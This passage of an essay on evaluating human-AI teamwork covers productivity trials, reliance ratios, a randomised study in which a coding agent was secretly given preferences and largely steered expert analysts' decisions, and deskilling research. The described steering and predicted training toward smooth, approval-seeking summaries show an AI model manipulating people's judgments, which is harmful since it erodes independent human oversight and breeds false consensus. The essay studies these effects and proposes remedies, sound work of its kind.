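Excluding tasks that a model can't solve alone makes sense for diagnosing bad teamwork, but it rules out positive complementarity. The model alone scores 100% on the remaining tasks by definition, so the team can at best match it. The benchmark can therefore measure how much a difficult teammate lowers the score, but it can't show when a good teammate would help.

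### Feeling faster

Engineers' own ratings may be a poor measure of whether the agent helps them, although they are much easier to collect. In the sessions that Imai and colleagues studied, people's ratings had almost no relation to the graded quality of the result. When quality was equal, people were somewhat less satisfied after more demanding sessions. With the charts, however, they were more confident in their result after a more demanding interaction, perhaps because they had put more effort into it.

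The best-known example is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

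The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the slowdown was measured with older tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

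METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. If AI would save a developer 10% of the time on 60 one-hour tasks and 60% on another 40, it would save her 30% overall, but if she submits only the first 60, the trial measures a 10% saving. Lower pay probably made this selection worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

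Other methods give larger but less certain figures. METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster in January 2026, and treated this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Time savings can overstate the benefit because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have done, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, but the answers are still self-reports.

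A newer design gives everyone the same task, so the choice of tasks can't affect the results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that people do better with the newer model, but comparing the two groups doesn't show whether either did better than its model would have done alone.

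Even when an agent makes one developer faster, it can create work for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was human review. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Suppose an agent cuts the time to write a change from four hours to two but raises a colleague's review time from one hour to two. The firm saves only one hour, because the reviewer's extra hour offsets half of the developer's savings. If review time already limited how many changes the firm could release, it can now release only half as many.

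## Whether the person still exercises independent judgment

If the engineer had accepted all 100 of her agent's diagnoses, 80 of the final answers would have been right instead of 74, but nobody would have been checking the agent. A company that counts on her to notice the agent's mistakes has to know how she treats its advice, as well as how good the results are. Researchers call the aim *appropriate reliance*, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

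| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Agent wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

An engineer's rate of agreement with the agent doesn't show how often she accepts its wrong diagnoses or rejects its correct ones. Suppose the agent diagnoses 100 faults and gets 80 right. An engineer who accepts those 80 diagnoses and corrects the other 20 agrees with the agent 80% of the time and makes no mistakes. A colleague who rejects 20 of the correct diagnoses and accepts all the wrong ones also agrees with it 80% of the time, but gets 40 faults wrong.

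### Changing one's mind at the right times

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that keep these errors apart. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out, the ratios are

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice / all wrong first answers that meet right advice

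relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice / all right first answers that meet wrong advice.

The engineer, working alone, found the right cause of 60 faults. Suppose she and a colleague had each written down a diagnosis of every fault before seeing the agent's, and their first answers were the same.

| First answers | Faults | Engineer right in the end | Colleague right in the end |
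|---|---|---|---|
| Person and agent both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the agent right | 30 | 16 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 74 |

The engineer's relative AI reliance is 16/30, or 53%, and her relative self-reliance is 8/10, or 80%. Her colleague's figures are 80% and 0%. They finish with the same score, but he gives up every right answer that the agent contradicts. She should follow the agent's advice more often.

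Estimating the ratios takes a lot of data, because each one uses only cases where either the person or the agent is initially right and the other is wrong. A self-reliance of eight cases out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 94%. If the agent is right 98% of the time and the engineer would be right about half of the rest, collecting even ten cases for measuring self-reliance takes 1,000 diagnoses.

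Measuring AI reliance and self-reliance separately shows effects that a single total hides. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the case's features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain didn't come from catching more of the AI's mistakes.

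### Trust and reliance

The engineer's trust in her agent is only loosely connected to how much she relies on it, though asking her about trust would be much easier. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude of willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

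People may also be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, although the agents averaged seven to nine years in the job. The students admitted this influence, while the agents mostly insisted that they had gone by the property and the neighbourhood.

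### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

All of these measures require somebody to know the right answer, but much of an engineer's work has no right answer. She might reasonably judge the checkout repair by response times or by the number of completed orders. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make such choices themselves when an agent does the rest of the work.

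Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in October 2026 without needing a right answer. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with Claude Code for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members and wanted to know whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The analysts had to settle four questions on the way:

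- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers.

For each question, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions. Because the agent's side was random, any tendency for participants to end up on that side had to come from the agent.

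| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical questions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

On the four analytical questions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 72-point difference in the table is the same result, since 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The result is what we would see if the coin determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% themselves, matching the coin half of the time.

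The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, and a difference that large would appear fairly often by chance. But the agent could still affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices, because each could move the estimated productivity gain by several points and the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. The agent's assigned preferences on those four questions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it is easy to see how an agent that steers the steps of an analysis could influence its conclusion with little need to argue for it.

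Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), nobody suspected that the agent's position had been fixed beforehand. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

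The 15% means that a company can't detect deference by reading the reasons people write down. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, likewise concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. But the 15% doesn't prove that people were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone who asks an analyst why she used yield per hectare expects to hear about farming, not about who suggested it. Someone convinced by a colleague would probably also give the argument without mentioning the colleague.

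### Following defensible advice

None of these analysts made a mistake by following the agent, since both options were defensible. Most also had little reason to resist, because they knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and the agent gave them honest arguments. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or simply went along.

Deferring to the agent may even have improved the experts' work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. However, only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese news report. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start, and the 55% represents only six people.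 An organisation that only wants competent analyses could still reasonably accept the deference.

KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This is harder to accept if the analyst's signature is supposed to show that a second person considered the question. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The result itself contains no errors, so a reviewer looking for them would not detect the problem.

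The problem grows when many people use the same agent. Without instructions, the agent in this study chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two analysts who work alone and choose at random on the four analytical questions would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If each instead follows the same agent's preference 86% of the time, they would agree on any one question 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. A manager who asked both would take their agreement as confirmation, though much of it came from one model. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry this false consensus could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

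The trial has limits beyond its size. The agent was instructed to advocate, and one that merely has a default may influence people less. Participants did a single task with synthetic data and no money at stake, and almost a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started, though random assignment still protects the main comparison. The trial also had no group advised by a human colleague, and people give too much weight to the first suggestion they hear, whoever makes it. The trial therefore shows that the agent's preference mattered a great deal, but not that an agent sways people more than a confident coworker would.

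Neither research experience nor education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, though with 50 participants only a large difference would have been detectable. The Transmitter describes a comparable result from medicine. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid. Six is a small sample, but a hospital would have picked these readers to supervise the system.

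### The ironies of automation

Those readers did worse while the aid was switched on. Over months of working with an agent, people may also become worse at the job itself, and so at judging how the agent does it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that this decline is already happening.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined industrial plants that mostly ran themselves. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But an operator who rarely controls the plant by hand loses the skill, and failures are likely to be unusual and to require more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their trade by hand, and that later ones would not have that experience.

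Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents. A developer who delegates her programming gets less practice at looking for evidence, doubting an answer and recognising an abnormal result. The paper also describes a feedback loop that those plants didn't have. Companies use people's approvals to judge and train agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries, which will make the next review even worse.

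This is a position paper with no new experiments. The training loop in particular is a plausible prediction, but nobody has yet measured the whole loop. The authors consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives the user a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Some of the evidence they cite is people's own reports of losing focus, which are worth taking seriously but provide little information about how much skill anyone has lost.

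### Endoscopists and programmers

Few studies have measured a loss of skill. The most discussed case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

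| Examinations without AI | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall is 6 percentage points, but allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 1.5 and 10.5. If the doctors had lost some of their ability, patients got worse care whenever the AI was off.

Other things changed too. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients were also different, and fewer of them may have had adenomas. Even with the AI, the later examinations found adenomas only about 25% of the time, which is below the earlier rate without it and hints that something besides skill had changed. Once the AI was introduced, the centres assigned it by date, so doctors weren't simply saving it for difficult patients. But no centre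 went without AI throughout, so there was no comparison that would have revealed a general decline.

A drop within three months could also reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to a machine marking the screen may scan it less actively when the marks are missing, and might recover after a few weeks without them. The effect on the patient examined that day is the same either way, but a hospital would treat a habit and a lost skill differently.

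In software development, there is better evidence on people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to review an agent's work. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17-point gap in quiz scores is about a quarter of the unassisted group's score, so Dobler (2026), in *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?*, understates it by describing it as 17% worse understanding.

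Random assignment rules out most other explanations for that gap, but the gap might still close with practice. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The study concerns skills that people never acquired, so it supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators more than the claim that experienced engineers are getting worse.

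If an experienced engineer lost about a fifth of her skill, the rate the colonoscopy figures suggest, she would go from catching 50% of harmful commands to catching about 40%. At a 1% chance of harm, asking her a question that costs one dollar would then be worthwhile only if the potential loss were at least about $250, up from $200. A company could tolerate that change, but it would have more difficulty with a team in which nobody had ever learned to find a fault without an agent.

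### Deciding before the agent does

Mitchell and colleagues list over a dozen remedies, and one of the simplest is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, with 199 participants. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. However, participants preferred the designs that helped them least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

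The coin-flip trial suggests that having people take a side before the agent does would bring a modest gain on judgment calls. The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of decisions, so people could often have gone first. But when participants had a view and the agent opposed it, 60% switched, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed with them.

If everyone had taken a side first, and the agent had agreed with them half of the time, they would have chosen the agent's option in about 77% of decisions (the average of 93% when it agreed and 60% when it disagreed), instead of 86%. The figure might be lower if writing a view down makes people defend it harder. But it might also be higher, because people who gave their view unprompted probably held stronger views than those who didn't.

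Someone who commits to a wrong diagnosis before seeing the agent's answer may cling to it when the agent is right, which would raise the self-reliance ratio and lower the AI-reliance ratio. Answering first also takes time, so it suits a few decisions per job rather than every command. But it gives the company a record of first answers, which it needs to calculate both ratios.

### Working without the agent

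Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI. The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Shen and Tamkin's developers learned more without the assistant, which supports unaided practice for people who are new to a tool. But in the colonoscopy study, nearly half of the later examinations took place without AI, so if the doctors did lose skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

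The engineer could practise without the agent on old faults whose causes her team already knows, which would not delay any repairs. If she diagnosed two a month, she would have 24 results after a year. That is enough to notice a drop in her accuracy from 60% to 20%, but not one from 60% to 50%.

### Hearing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. This addresses the problem in their trial, where the agent argued for only one side. But they didn't test the proposal, and the experiments on explanations suggest that more text from an AI can make people more compliant without making them more discerning. An agent could also present both options and still favour one through order or wording. It also has to recognise that there is a choice to present, which is difficult when one option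 seems obvious.

A second coin-flip trial could settle much of this if the researchers kept the hidden preferences, had half of the agents argue for both options, and measured how much the 72-point effect shrank. Until someone runs it, an engineer can ask for both cases with little effort. Turner suggests putting the request in the standing instructions file that coding agents read at the start of a job, so that the agent states each choice and why a competent analyst might decide otherwise.

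She won't want this for every choice. KIberblick reports that the researchers advise teams to settle in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment, and to set aside time for them. For the checkout repair, she might let the agent choose the test software, but decide for herself whether success means faster pages or more completed orders, and write her answer down before she opens the session.
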